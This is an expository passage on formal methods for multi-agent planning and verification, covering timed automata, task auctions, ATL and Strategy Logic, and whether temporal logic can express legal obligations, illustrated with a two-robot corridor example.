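Counting steps works when all moves take the same time. When they don't, the usual model is a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same rate and can be reset to zero. A guard is a condition on a move that determines when the automaton may take it, and an invariant is a condition on a location that limits how long the automaton may stay there.

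Suppose crossing the corridor takes A between three and five seconds. A clock *x* starts at zero when A enters. The location "A inside" has the invariant *x* ≤ 5, and the move out of it has the guard *x* ≥ 3. The model has a run on which A is still inside when B enters if B enters four seconds after A, but not if B waits more than five seconds.

A state of a timed automaton is a location together with the exact value of every clock, so there are infinitely many states. Model checkers therefore group the clock values into zones, which are sets defined by constraints such as 3 ≤ *x* ≤ 5, and search the zones instead of individual states.

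Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden used this approach to plan for autonomous wheel loaders in a quarry, a case that Volvo Construction Equipment provided. The loaders dig stones from a pile, carry them to a primary crusher, and take the crushed stones to a secondary one. They must also recharge when their batteries run low. *TAMAA*, by Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu, describes a tool that first uses a path-finding algorithm to compute travel times between the work sites, avoiding fixed obstacles. It then generates timed automata for each loader's movements, tasks and battery, and uses the model checker UPPAAL to check whether some run finishes all the work within the time limit. If so, UPPAAL returns the fastest such run, and the tool turns it into a plan.

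In a simulated area with four work sites, it took half a second to compute a plan for one loader that had to empty the pile and recharge on the way. For a single loader with 100 sites and 100 tasks, it took 14 seconds. Adding vehicles made the problem much harder, as the middle column below shows for three tasks at three sites.

| Vehicles | Fixed durations | Durations that vary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 s | 0.005 s |
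| 3 | 2 s | 0.22 s |
| 4 | 20,160 s (5.6 hours) | 18.1 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 53.8 minutes |
| 6 | Not reported | Out of memory |

The right-hand column comes from Gu's dissertation, where the environment determines when an action ends, within known limits. A single run is not enough as a plan in this setting, because the vehicles have to react to when actions actually end. Gu used UPPAAL TIGA, a related tool that constructs strategies for timed games. It was faster, although the problem is harder in principle. The two columns are not directly comparable, however, because TIGA searches for any strategy that works, while the first tool searches for the fastest run.

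To handle more than five vehicles, Gu combined model checking with reinforcement learning. Random simulations generate sample runs, a learning algorithm extracts a strategy from them, and the model checker verifies the model under that strategy. If the check fails, the tool collects more samples and tries again. Any strategy that passes is correct, but the method may fail to find one even if one exists. Learned strategies can take up a lot of memory, but discarding the entries that the model checker never reached saved up to 99.95 per cent of it.

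MALTA, the group's later toolset, puts a graphical interface on top of path finding and scheduling, so engineers can draw the site instead of writing automata. In the quarry tests, path-finding time grew linearly with the number of vehicles because MALTA computes each vehicle's path separately, while scheduling time grew exponentially because it schedules all the vehicles together.

These quarry plans don't rule out collisions, since the vehicles' paths may overlap. The method leaves moving obstacles to a separate control layer, which Gu and colleagues assume works correctly. Gu later model-checked a collision-avoidance algorithm for that layer and found two scenarios in which a collision was inevitable. An improved version passed the check in an environment with one moving obstacle.

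### Dividing the work among robots

Faruq's thesis deals with teams of robots that may break down. Each robot has its own MDP, each task has an automaton, and another automaton detects violations of a safety requirement. The direct approach is to take the product of all these MDPs and automata and run value iteration on it. On a grid of 25 locations, with one task and no breakdowns, this product had 96 states for one robot, 1,144 for two, 13,754 for three and 164,268 for four, which took about 12 minutes. Each additional task nearly doubled the number of states, and the computation ran out of memory with four robots and three tasks.

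One of Faruq's alternatives separates assigning the tasks from planning how to do them. It auctions the tasks one at a time. In each round, every robot uses value iteration on its own small model, instead of the joint model, to work out how well it could do the open tasks, and bids on one of them. The robot with the best bid wins that task and uses the policy it computed for the bid as its plan.

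The algorithm then follows all the robots' policies together to find situations in which some robot can do nothing more, for example because it has broken down. In each case, it auctions the unfinished tasks again. The automata record partial progress, so if a robot fails after visiting *v*₅ but before *v*₄, its replacement only has to visit *v*₄. The algorithm handles the most probable situations first, so an operator short of time can stop it early and still have plans for the most likely failures.

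Faruq tested this on maps that included a warehouse of 123 locations. The default setup had four robots, each with a 0.2 chance of failing whenever it moved through one of 90 per cent of the locations. The auctions took less than two hours on average, most of it spent replanning after failures. Their plans were expected to complete more tasks than those from a sampling-based search of the joint model given at least as much time. But computation time grew almost exponentially with the number of robots.

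Separating allocation from planning may miss the best joint plan, because each robot bids without accounting for how the others' routes might combine with its own. Faruq can still compute the exact expected number of tasks that the resulting plan will complete, which gives the owner a guarantee even if the plan is not optimal. The guarantee assumes that the robots move in lockstep and can communicate at every step.

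Another of Faruq's methods handles allocation and planning together but places the robots' models one after another instead of multiplying them. The model can switch to the next robot only when no task is in progress. The tasks must be independent, and a single robot must be able to complete each one.

Some requirements, such as "never both in the corridor", apply to the robots jointly and can't be split into separate tasks. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) presents a method for such requirements when each agent moves independently of the others and the transition probabilities are known only within limits. The method is meant to certify a lower bound on the probability of success without the computation growing exponentially with the number of agents.

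### Requirements that cannot all be met

Faruq maximises the expected number of completed tasks because the probability of completing all of them can become useless as a goal. If a closed door makes one target unreachable, that probability is zero under every policy, so a policy that completes three of the four tasks scores no better than one that completes none.

Minimum-violation planning applies the same idea to requirements in general. The designer assigns a penalty for breaking each requirement and looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Each automaton gets extra moves that let it continue after a violation by incurring the penalty, so the product contains a path to the goal even when the requirements conflict. A shortest-path search finds the best plan when outcomes are deterministic, and value iteration can minimise the expected penalty when they are probabilistic.

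The effect of a penalty depends on whether it applies once per violation or to every step of it. A vehicle penalised once for breaking a speed limit has no reason to slow down again afterwards, but it does if every step above the limit adds to the penalty.

In the corridor with the unpredictable B, the choice of penalties can change A's plan. With two steps left, A cannot guarantee both getting through in time and never crashing. Suppose missing the deadline carries a penalty of 1 and a crash adds a penalty of *c*.

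| A's policy | In time | Crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at every step until through | 0.7776 | 0.216 | 0.2224 + 0.216*c* |
| Wait, then go | 0.7524 | 0.164 | 0.2476 + 0.164*c* |
| Go only once B is through | 0.162 | 0 | 0.838 |

The best plan depends on the crash penalty *c*, which the calculation does not determine. If *c* is below about 0.48, A should go immediately. Between 0.48 and 3.6, it should wait one step and then go. Above 3.6, it should go only once B has gone through, even though it will then usually be late.

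A designer who does not want to assign a numerical penalty to a crash can rank the requirements instead. If avoiding a crash comes first and the deadline only breaks ties, the last policy is best. This strict ranking lowers A's chance of being on time from 0.7776 to 0.162, and it would do so even if a crash were minor. Faruq uses a similar ranking, with completed tasks first and the cost of the robots' actions second.

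### Planning during the journey

Most of these plans are computed before the robots set off, using a map assumed to be correct. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) consider a robot that has to visit region 1 and then region 2 but has only probabilities for where they are. They build this uncertainty into the product automaton and use value iteration to replan while the robot is moving.

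A robot that plans as it moves has to plan quickly. In an earlier attempt to connect the model checker SPIN to a simulated car, a check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages brought the delay to about three seconds. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, avoided this delay by writing a small model checker that is specific to one robot and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

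When the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle, the program builds a small transition system of possible turns and straight drives. It labels a state *safe* if the robot can get there without hitting anything, and *horizon* if the way ahead then looks clear. It checks the formula ¬(*safe* U (*safe* ∧ *horizon*)), which means that no safe path leads to a clear view. A counterexample is a safe path to a clear view, and the robot follows it. The plans have two to four steps.

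Planning never took longer than 22 milliseconds, against the researchers' limit of 100, and the search used about three kilobytes of memory. The researchers compared the robot with a simpler version that only reacts to the nearest obstacle. In a dead end, with 45 runs for each version, the planning robot took significantly shorter paths and had no collisions, while the simpler version had three. The difference in collisions is weak evidence on its own, because if both versions were equally safe, the simpler one would have all three collisions about one time in eight. In two five-minute runs in a larger enclosure, the simpler version collided six times and was stuck in the dead end for more than a minute each time. The planning robot again had no collisions.

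Chandler and colleagues also give an informal proof that their robot cannot get trapped in a corner by alternating left and right turns, although they note that it could still get caught in other loops. The proof assumes that nothing else in the environment moves. The robot only avoids obstacles and has no destination. To reach one, it would have to work out its own position, which can add hundreds of milliseconds to every plan.

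## What agents can enforce whatever the others do

The value iteration for A and an unpredictable B in the corridor used a fixed probability of 0.2 that B goes at each step. The resulting figures do not hold if B's designer has read A's program and wants A to fail. A guarantee that holds against any B requires a model that leaves B's choices open.

### Concurrent games and ATL

In a concurrent game, several agents choose actions at the same time, and their joint action determines the next state. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli define such a game much like a transition system, except that each agent has its own set of actions and every joint action leads from a state to exactly one next state. A strategy specifies which action an agent takes after each finite sequence of states.

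The constructed corridor fits this definition if the floor is dry, so a robot that goes alone always gets through. Modelling a wet floor requires either probabilities or a third agent, the floor, that chooses which robots slip.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express what groups of agents can enforce. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the agents in group C have strategies under which φ holds on every run from that state, whatever the other agents do. The agents in C choose their strategies first, and the others can then respond knowing those strategies.

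In the dry corridor, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash is true at the start because A can always wait. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F (A through) is false because B may never move or may go at the same step as A. The formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F done is true because the robots can achieve done by working together.

Even if an agent cannot enforce a goal, its opponents may be unable to prevent it. Suppose A wants exactly one robot to get through at the next step. A cannot enforce this because B may make the same choice, and B cannot prevent it because A may make the opposite choice. This happens only because the robots choose simultaneously. If they took turns, for any LTL goal, either A could enforce the goal or B could enforce its negation.

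ATL contains CTL as a special case. As Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019) explain in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, a property holds on all runs exactly when the empty group can enforce it, and on some run exactly when all the agents together can enforce it.

### Forcing the next step

To check an ATL formula, a model checker repeatedly computes the states from which a group of agents C can force the next state into a given set. In these states, the members of C have a joint action that leads into the set whatever the other agents do.

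For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F φ, the checker starts with the states where φ holds and keeps adding the states from which C can force the next step into the set. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G φ, it starts with the same states but removes those from which C cannot force the next step to stay in the set. In both cases it stops when the set no longer changes. The dry corridor needs at most two rounds of changes:

| Formula | Starting set | First round | Second round | True at the start? |
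|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash | All states except crash | No change | | Yes |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F (A through) | A through, done | Adds "B through" | No change | No |
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F done | Done | Adds "A through" and "B through" | Adds "both waiting" | Yes |

In the second row, A can go once B is through. From "both waiting", A may crash if it goes, and nothing may change if it waits, so no action of A guarantees that the next state is in the set.

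The computation also produces a strategy that depends only on the current state, because the checker can record the action that forces the step from each state. According to *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008), the original algorithm takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the size of the formula. The number of transitions still multiplies with each added agent, as in ordinary model checking.

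ATL requires a ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ directly in front of every temporal operator. ATL\* drops this restriction, so a group's goal can be any LTL formula, such as one for visiting one location and then another. The strategies now need memory, which a deterministic automaton provides, as it does for a Markov decision process. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli turn the combination of model and automaton into a turn-based game between two players. One player picks the joint action of C, then the other sees it and picks the actions of all the other agents.

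Checking ATL\* can take doubly exponential time. In one test, two agents had to bring a counter to a series of values in order before the task ended. With 19 or more values, none of the three programs used to build the automaton could finish.

### Random choices

A stochastic game is a concurrent game in which the joint choice determines a probability distribution over next states. Probabilistic ATL expresses bounds on the probability with which a group can guarantee an outcome. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions such as whether the control system of Perun, an 11.5-metre research rocket, can keep the rocket on a safe trajectory with at least a given probability.

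In the wet corridor, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ P≥0.972 [F^≤3 done] is true, because A can keep trying to go until it gets through, and B can then follow. A model without probabilities would treat the floor as an opponent that could make A slip forever, so even the two robots together could not enforce F done.

Acting alone, A has a harder problem. If A's strategy is deterministic and B knows it, A has no chance of getting through, because B can wait as long as A does and then go at the same step.

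Random choices change this completely. Suppose that, while both robots are waiting, A goes with probability 0.01 at each step. Once B is through, A goes freely. If B waits forever, A eventually gets through with probability 1. The worst B for A is one that goes at every step. Let *p* be the probability that A goes, and *v* the probability that it gets through against this B. A avoids a crash at the current step with probability 1 − *p*. B then gets through with probability 0.9, after which A is certain to follow, or it slips and the situation repeats. So

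*v* = (1 − *p*)(0.9 + 0.1*v*), which gives *v* = 0.9(1 − *p*) / (0.9 + 0.1*p*).

For *p* = 0.01, this is about 0.989. A smaller *p* gives a better guarantee, but A then takes longer to get past a B that never moves:

| Probability that A goes | Lowest probability that A gets through | Average number of steps if B never moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.890 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 111 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,111 |

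The guarantee approaches 1 but never reaches it. Any strategy that can get A past a waiting B must at some step give "go" a probability above zero. B can wait until that step and then go, which causes a crash with the same probability. If A never goes while both are waiting, B can wait forever. A therefore has no best strategy, since a smaller *p* always improves its guarantee.

B may know the figure 0.01, but it must not be able to predict the individual draws. If B can predict the output of A's random number generator, A's choices are no better than deterministic ones.

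With a deadline, A can't afford to wait this long. With one step left, A can guarantee nothing, because B can go. With two steps left, A's probability of getting through in time depends on both robots' present choices:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 0.9 |
| A waits | 0.81 | 0 |

If A goes with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability 0.81(1 − *q*) when B goes and 0.9*q* when B waits. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.474, and A then succeeds with probability 0.426 whatever B does. Any other *q* gives A a lower probability of success against one of B's choices.

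Value iteration still works if the checker solves a small game of this kind in every state at every round. With three steps left, the guarantee rises to 0.607. Against the B that goes with probability 0.2, A's chances were 0.778 with two steps left and 0.816 with three, so the guarantee is much lower, but it doesn't depend on knowing B. All these figures assume that the slip probability is exact.

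### Strategies as objects

ATL has no names for strategies, so an ATL formula cannot require two agents to follow the same one. Strategy Logic adds these names, which lets a formula state that requirement. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced the logic for two players who take turns, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to any number of agents who choose simultaneously.

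A formula of Strategy Logic says "there is a strategy *x*" (∃*x*) or "for all strategies *y*" (∀*y*), and then binds agents to these strategies. For example, (A, *x*) means that A follows *x*. ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* (A, *x*)(B, *y*) G ¬crash.

Suppose the owner of both robots wants to install the same program on each. The formula ∃*x* (A, *x*)(B, *x*) F done is true if a single strategy, used by both robots, can get them both through. It is false even on a dry floor, because the robots take the same action at every step, so they either keep waiting or crash. The formula ∃*x* ∃*y* (A, *x*)(B, *y*) F done, which lets each robot have its own strategy, is true.

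Random choices can break the tie between identical programs. If each robot independently goes with probability 0.01 while both are waiting, the robots in the wet corridor crash with probability 0.0056. Otherwise both get through.

This expressive power makes checking a model against a formula very hard. The time required is only polynomial in the size of the model, but Mogavero and colleagues prove that it is non-elementary in the length of the formula, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" can add another exponential.

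The difficulty comes from how strategies may depend on each other. In "for all *y* there is an *x*", the choice of *x* may depend on everything *y* prescribes, even in situations that never arise. In the one-goal fragment, a formula states a single goal for each set of strategies. An agent's choice at each point then needs to depend only on what the other strategies prescribe along the same sequence of states. This fragment includes ATL\* and is no harder to check than ATL\* in the worst case.

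Tools for problems of the same theoretical difficulty can differ enormously in practical performance. MCMAS is a model checker for systems of several agents that represents sets of states by decision diagrams, and one version handles the one-goal fragment. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared it with their own tool, ATL\*AS, on a scheduling problem in which processes compete for a resource. For each process, the tools had to check whether it can ensure that it never waits forever.

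| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS for the one-goal fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s (17 hours) |

With six processes, ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times faster. The ATL\*AS paper attributes this to newer methods for building the automaton and solving the game, as well as to the simpler logic. The model is tiny by the standards of ordinary model checking.

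### What an agent can see

These methods assume that every agent sees the whole state. If an agent sees only part of it, a checker may report a strategy that the agent cannot carry out. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) therefore specifies which states look alike to each agent. If two sequences of states look alike to an agent at every step, its strategy must choose the same action after both.

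If A has no memory and cannot see B's side of the corridor, it has only two deterministic strategies before it gets through. It can always wait, and never get through, or always go, and crash if B goes too. It can also go with probability 0.01 at every step, which gets it through with probability at least 0.988 against any B, as it did when A could see. The only difference is that A may now wait a long time after B has left.

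Which states look alike to an agent also determines what it knows. An agent knows φ in a state if φ is true in every state it cannot tell apart from that one. After B gets through, the blind A does not know this, because "both waiting" looks the same to it. Lomuscio and Penczek also define knowledge for groups. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

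The dining cryptographers example illustrates a requirement on knowledge. Three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner. Each flips a coin that only he and his right-hand neighbour can see, then announces whether the two coins he can see match. If he paid, he announces the opposite. The number of neighbouring pairs of coins that differ is always even, so an odd number of announced differences means that one of the three paid. In that case, a cryptographer who did not pay must know that one of the others paid but must not know which. A formula with knowledge operators states both parts, and MCMAS can check it.

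An agent may also have a winning strategy without knowing it. Kurpiewski and colleagues distinguish objective ability, which requires a strategy that works from the actual state, from subjective ability, which requires one that works from every state the agent considers possible. If B is already through, the blind A has objective ability, since it only has to keep going. It lacks subjective ability to get through with probability 1, because it also considers "both waiting" possible, and no strategy guarantees this from there.

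### When no algorithm can decide

Memory should help an agent that can observe only part of the system, because it can combine observations made at different times. But the model-checking problem for ATL is undecidable when such agents have perfect recall, meaning that their strategies may depend on everything they have observed. For years this result was based on unpublished work, until Dima and Ţiplea published a proof.

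The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers with an endless tape and a head that moves along it from cell to cell. For each machine, there is a game with three agents in which agents 1 and 2 can keep a fact called *ok* true forever exactly when the machine never halts. The formula for this is just ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G *ok*. An algorithm that could check it in every such game could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

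A finite game can imitate an endless tape because the agents can't see everything. Agent 3's choices split the game into many possible runs, some for tape cells and others for the gaps between them. Agent 1 can't tell the run for a cell from the run for the gap to its right, and agent 2 can't tell the run for that gap from the run for the next cell. When the machine's head has to move one cell to the right, agent 1 must take the action that stands for this move in the run for the head's present cell, or *ok* becomes false. Agent 1 must therefore take the same action in the run for the gap. Agent 2 has to repeat the action there to keep *ok* true, so it must also take that action in the run for the next cell, which now contains the head.

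The relay works because each of the two agents sees something the other does not. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem becomes decidable again for some classes of games, such as those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next.

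### Strategies with limited memory

The usual way to make the problem decidable is to limit the agents' memory. For example, a memoryless agent that can distinguish 40 kinds of state and has two actions in each has 2⁴⁰ deterministic strategies, about a trillion. A checker can in principle fix each strategy in turn and check the model that remains. The problem is still hard because an action chosen for one state also applies in every other state that looks the same to the agent, so the checker generally can't build a good strategy one state at a time.

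Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli avoid the problem differently in a cybersecurity scenario where two defenders, who see only warning signs, protect five servers against an attacker. The model treats the defenders as if they saw everything, but limits what they may do on each server according to how suspicious its warning signs are. They computed the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that no server was still compromised after ten steps. This minimum ranged from 10 to 14, depending on the rule for measuring suspicion. It may be too low for real defenders, because the model lets defenders choose among their permitted actions using facts that real defenders could not see.

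Another approach limits how complicated a strategy may be. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action", with a default at the end. "If B is through, go; otherwise wait" is an example. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) also gives each agent a budget for its actions, since a drone whose plan satisfies every condition may still run out of battery. The paper shows that a check takes polynomial time if both the budget and the size of the strategies have fixed limits.

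However, the number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the size limit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, to propose strategies and a model checker to accept or reject them. If the checker rejects a proposal but a strategy might still exist, the language model gets an explanation and one more attempt.

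They built a collection of 4,211 problems and reported results on 1,411 of them. The final proposal was wrong in 41 cases. In another 72, the language model offered no valid strategy although one seemed to exist. The researchers counted the other 92 per cent as correct. They left out 51 problems on which the language model ran out of space for its answer.

A wrong proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee, because the model checker verifies every strategy it accepts. But failing to find a strategy does not show that none exists. Some of the 72 failures may have been correct answers, since the test for whether a strategy existed ignored the limit on its size.

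The method scales to larger problems than exhaustive search. It handled a problem with 50 states and a group of 11 agents in about 200 seconds, while an exhaustive search tool ran out of time at 14 states and three agents. Problems still have to fit into the language model's input, which limits their size.

### Opponents with goals of their own

A guarantee against everything B might do has to cover the case where B crashes on purpose, even though B would then lose its own chance to get through. Such a guarantee is sensible if B may be hostile or faulty, but it is probably too pessimistic if B just wants to get to the other end.

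Rational verification instead checks what happens if every agent pursues its own goal. It usually assumes that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Strategy Logic can express that a requirement holds in some equilibria or in all of them, because it can compare an agent's strategy with the alternatives while the other agents keep theirs.

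Suppose each robot in the wet corridor tries to maximise its own probability of getting through, with no deadline. Then both get through with probability 1 in every equilibrium. A can bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1 by going rarely and at random, whatever B's strategy is. If a combination of strategies gave A less than 1, A could do better by switching to such a strategy, so the combination would not be an equilibrium. The same holds for B. Neither robot can ensure alone that both get through, but this follows from each pursuing its own objective.

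With a deadline of two steps, the answer depends on the equilibrium. In one equilibrium, A goes until it is through, while B waits. A then gets through in time with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.81. B cannot do better, because going earlier would cause a crash. In another equilibrium, the robots swap roles. "B is through within two steps with probability at least 0.9" therefore holds in some equilibria but not all.

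Both equilibria give A far more than the 0.426 it can guarantee by itself. But they help only if the robots agree on which one to follow. If A follows the equilibrium in which A goes first, and B follows the one in which B goes first, they crash immediately. A proof that a requirement holds in every equilibrium doesn't rule out this crash, because their combined strategies are not an equilibrium.

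The model checker PRISM-games can construct strategies for stochastic games, and its extensions handle equilibria. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that these methods need an explicit model of the game. Their method learns by trial and error when the probabilities are unknown. An automaton for each agent's temporal goal follows each round of play. In the basic case, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts at the end and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals its probability of meeting the goal.

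After training, they estimated these probabilities from fresh rounds of play. They also tested whether the strategies were close to an equilibrium by giving each agent extra training while the others' strategies stayed fixed. If an agent improved a lot, the strategies were not stable. The test cannot prove that an equilibrium exists, because the extra training may miss a better strategy.

The researchers tried several learning methods on eight games and reported the best-performing agent in each. Its estimated probability of meeting its goal was above 0.9 in six games, and 0.817 and 0.503 in the other two. The 0.817 came from a game about harvesting apples, where the agents' strategies were not very stable. Extra training raised the agents' probabilities by a total of 0.206, while the researchers had aimed for at most 0.05 for any single agent. They could prove convergence to an equilibrium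 for only one method, under certain conditions, and that method finished only one of the eight games within the 96-hour limit.

Sometimes no equilibrium meets an agent's requirement. In one pursuit game, a guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but the intruder could keep that probability down to about 0.13. Even with the tolerance of 0.05, the guard could not exceed 0.18 in any equilibrium, so further training would not have helped.

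## Whether temporal logic can express an obligation

Suppose robot A in the constructed corridor example has orders to wait until B is through. Let *early* label the states in which A goes before B is through. A model checker can easily test whether a plan satisfies G ¬*early*, but that formula may mean only that A never goes early, not that A is obliged to wait.

The difference matters wherever engineers check behaviour against laws. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) reviews 46 studies of this kind, from a search that ended in September 2017. Model checking was the usual technique, but researchers had not agreed on a common language for expressing laws, and most methods required people to extract the formal requirements manually. A mistake in that translation can let unlawful behaviour pass a correctly performed check.

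### Reading "obligatory" as "always"

Suppose "A ought not to go early" means G ¬*early*, where G means "always". A violation would then be G ¬*early* ∧ *early*, which is a contradiction because "always" includes the present. If A does go early, G ¬*early* is false at that moment, so on this reading A had no obligation that it could have violated.

Rules about what to do after a violation then become empty. "If A violates its orders, it must report this" turns into

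(G ¬*early* ∧ *early*) → F *report*.

The "if" part is never true, so the formula holds on every run, including runs where A goes early and never reports it. The opposite rule, that A must never report a violation, also holds on every run.

Reading "obligatory" as "eventually" fails because an agent can have a duty and never fulfill it. If a duty to deliver a parcel means F *delivered*, a robot that never delivers the parcel had no such duty. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, makes the same point about necessity in general. If "the car should stop at the stop sign" means that it stops in every possible world, then there is no possible world in which the car drives past the sign without stopping.

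This argument applies to formulas used to state that an obligation exists. Engineers more often use G ¬*early* as a test that a run passes or fails. However, the test alone does not specify what A should do after a failure.

### Chisholm's puzzle

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example of a library fine for overdue books. Such obligations are common in law and cause problems even in logics designed for obligations.

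In standard deontic logic, O *p* ("*p* is obligatory") means that *p* is true in every ideal world, where an ideal world is one in which everyone meets every obligation. The actual world need not be ideal, so O *p* and ¬*p* can both be true, which avoids the objection from violation. The logic's axiom D excludes conflicting obligations, so O *p* and O ¬*p* are never both true.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that this logic cannot represent properly.

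| Statement | Natural formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O *go* |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O (*go* → *tell*) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬*go* → O ¬*tell* |
| He does not go | ¬*go* |

The top two formulas imply O *tell*, and the bottom two imply O ¬*tell*. These two obligations together violate axiom D, although the four English sentences seem consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something must be wrong with the formulas, the logic or our intuitions.

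Changing the formulas removes the contradiction but makes one of the four statements redundant, although in English each adds something. If the rule about telling the neighbours becomes *go* → O *tell*, it follows from the fact that Jones does not go. If the rule against telling them becomes O (¬*go* → ¬*tell*), it follows from O *go*. The difficulty arises because Jones goes in every ideal world, so the ideal worlds don't determine what he should do if he stays at home.

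Adding time to the logic might help with Jones's duties, which concern different moments, but it does not resolve every contrary-to-duty obligation. Shea-Blymyer discusses a rule for holiday cottages under which there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. A white fence is a fence, so standard deontic logic turns the duty to have a white fence into a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the prohibition. Putting dates on these duties does not separate them, because the fence and its colour exist at the same time.

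### An invented Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, turned these doubts on LTL itself. Guido Governatori, then at the Australian research institute NICTA, invented a Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. It has three rules. (The letters A and B now stand for facts and not for the robots.)

- Collecting personal data (*A*) is forbidden without a court order (*C*).
- Destroying illegally collected personal data before accessing it (*B*) makes up for the illegal collection.
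- Collecting medical data (*D*) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data.

Medical data does not count as personal data under this Act. Suppose a company with no court order collects both kinds at once and then destroys the personal data unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal data, but it does not mean the company ever had permission. Collecting the medical data was therefore illegal, and nothing makes up for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

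He then translated the Act into LTL, writing a lasting prohibition on *A* as G ¬*A*. Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, and ¬G ¬*A* is equivalent to F *A*, so he used F *A* for "*A* is permitted".

A direct translation implied both G ¬*A* and F *A* when there was a court order, which is a contradiction. Its rule about compensation began with G ¬*A* ∧ *A*, which is never true. Governatori fixed the first problem by writing the exceptions into the conditions of the rules, and the second by adding an operator ⊗ for compensation. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later.

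| | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*) | Without a court order, *A* is forbidden, and *B* compensates for a violation |
| N2 | *C* → F *A* | With a court order, *A* is permitted |
| N3 | G ¬*A* → G ¬*D* | If *A* is forbidden, so is *D* |
| N4 | F *A* → F *D* | If *A* is permitted, so is *D* |

In the run for the company, *C* is never true, *A* and *D* happen together, and *B* happens at the next step. N1 holds because *B* follows *A*. N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 holds at the moment of collection because *A* happens, which makes G ¬*A* false, and it holds afterwards because *D* never happens again. N4 holds because *D* happens whenever *A* does. The formulas therefore accept a run that the lawyers called illegal.

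Governatori suggests that the paradox comes from a definition of permission that is not specific to LTL. A violation followed by compensation leaves the company in a state that is less than ideal but still legal. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the compensated collection counts as permitted, so collecting medical data is permitted too. He argues that standard deontic logic has the same paradox, and conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way does too.

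### Sorting runs instead

*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016), a short reply, located the fault in the translation. F *A* means that *A* will happen, not that *A* is permitted. N2 obliges a company that has a court order to use it. N3 was meant to extend the ban on *A* to *D*, but it stops applying as soon as someone breaks the ban on *A*.

They proposed to leave obligations and permissions out of the formulas and to describe the runs that the Act allows.

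| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G (*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*)) |
| Weakly compliant | F (¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G (¬*C* ∧ *A* → F *B*) ∧ G (¬*C* → ¬*D*) |
| Violating | F (¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F *B*))) |

A run is fully compliant if nobody collects personal or medical data without a court order. It is weakly compliant if someone collects personal data without an order at least once, the data is destroyed afterwards every time, and nobody collects medical data without an order. All other runs are violating.

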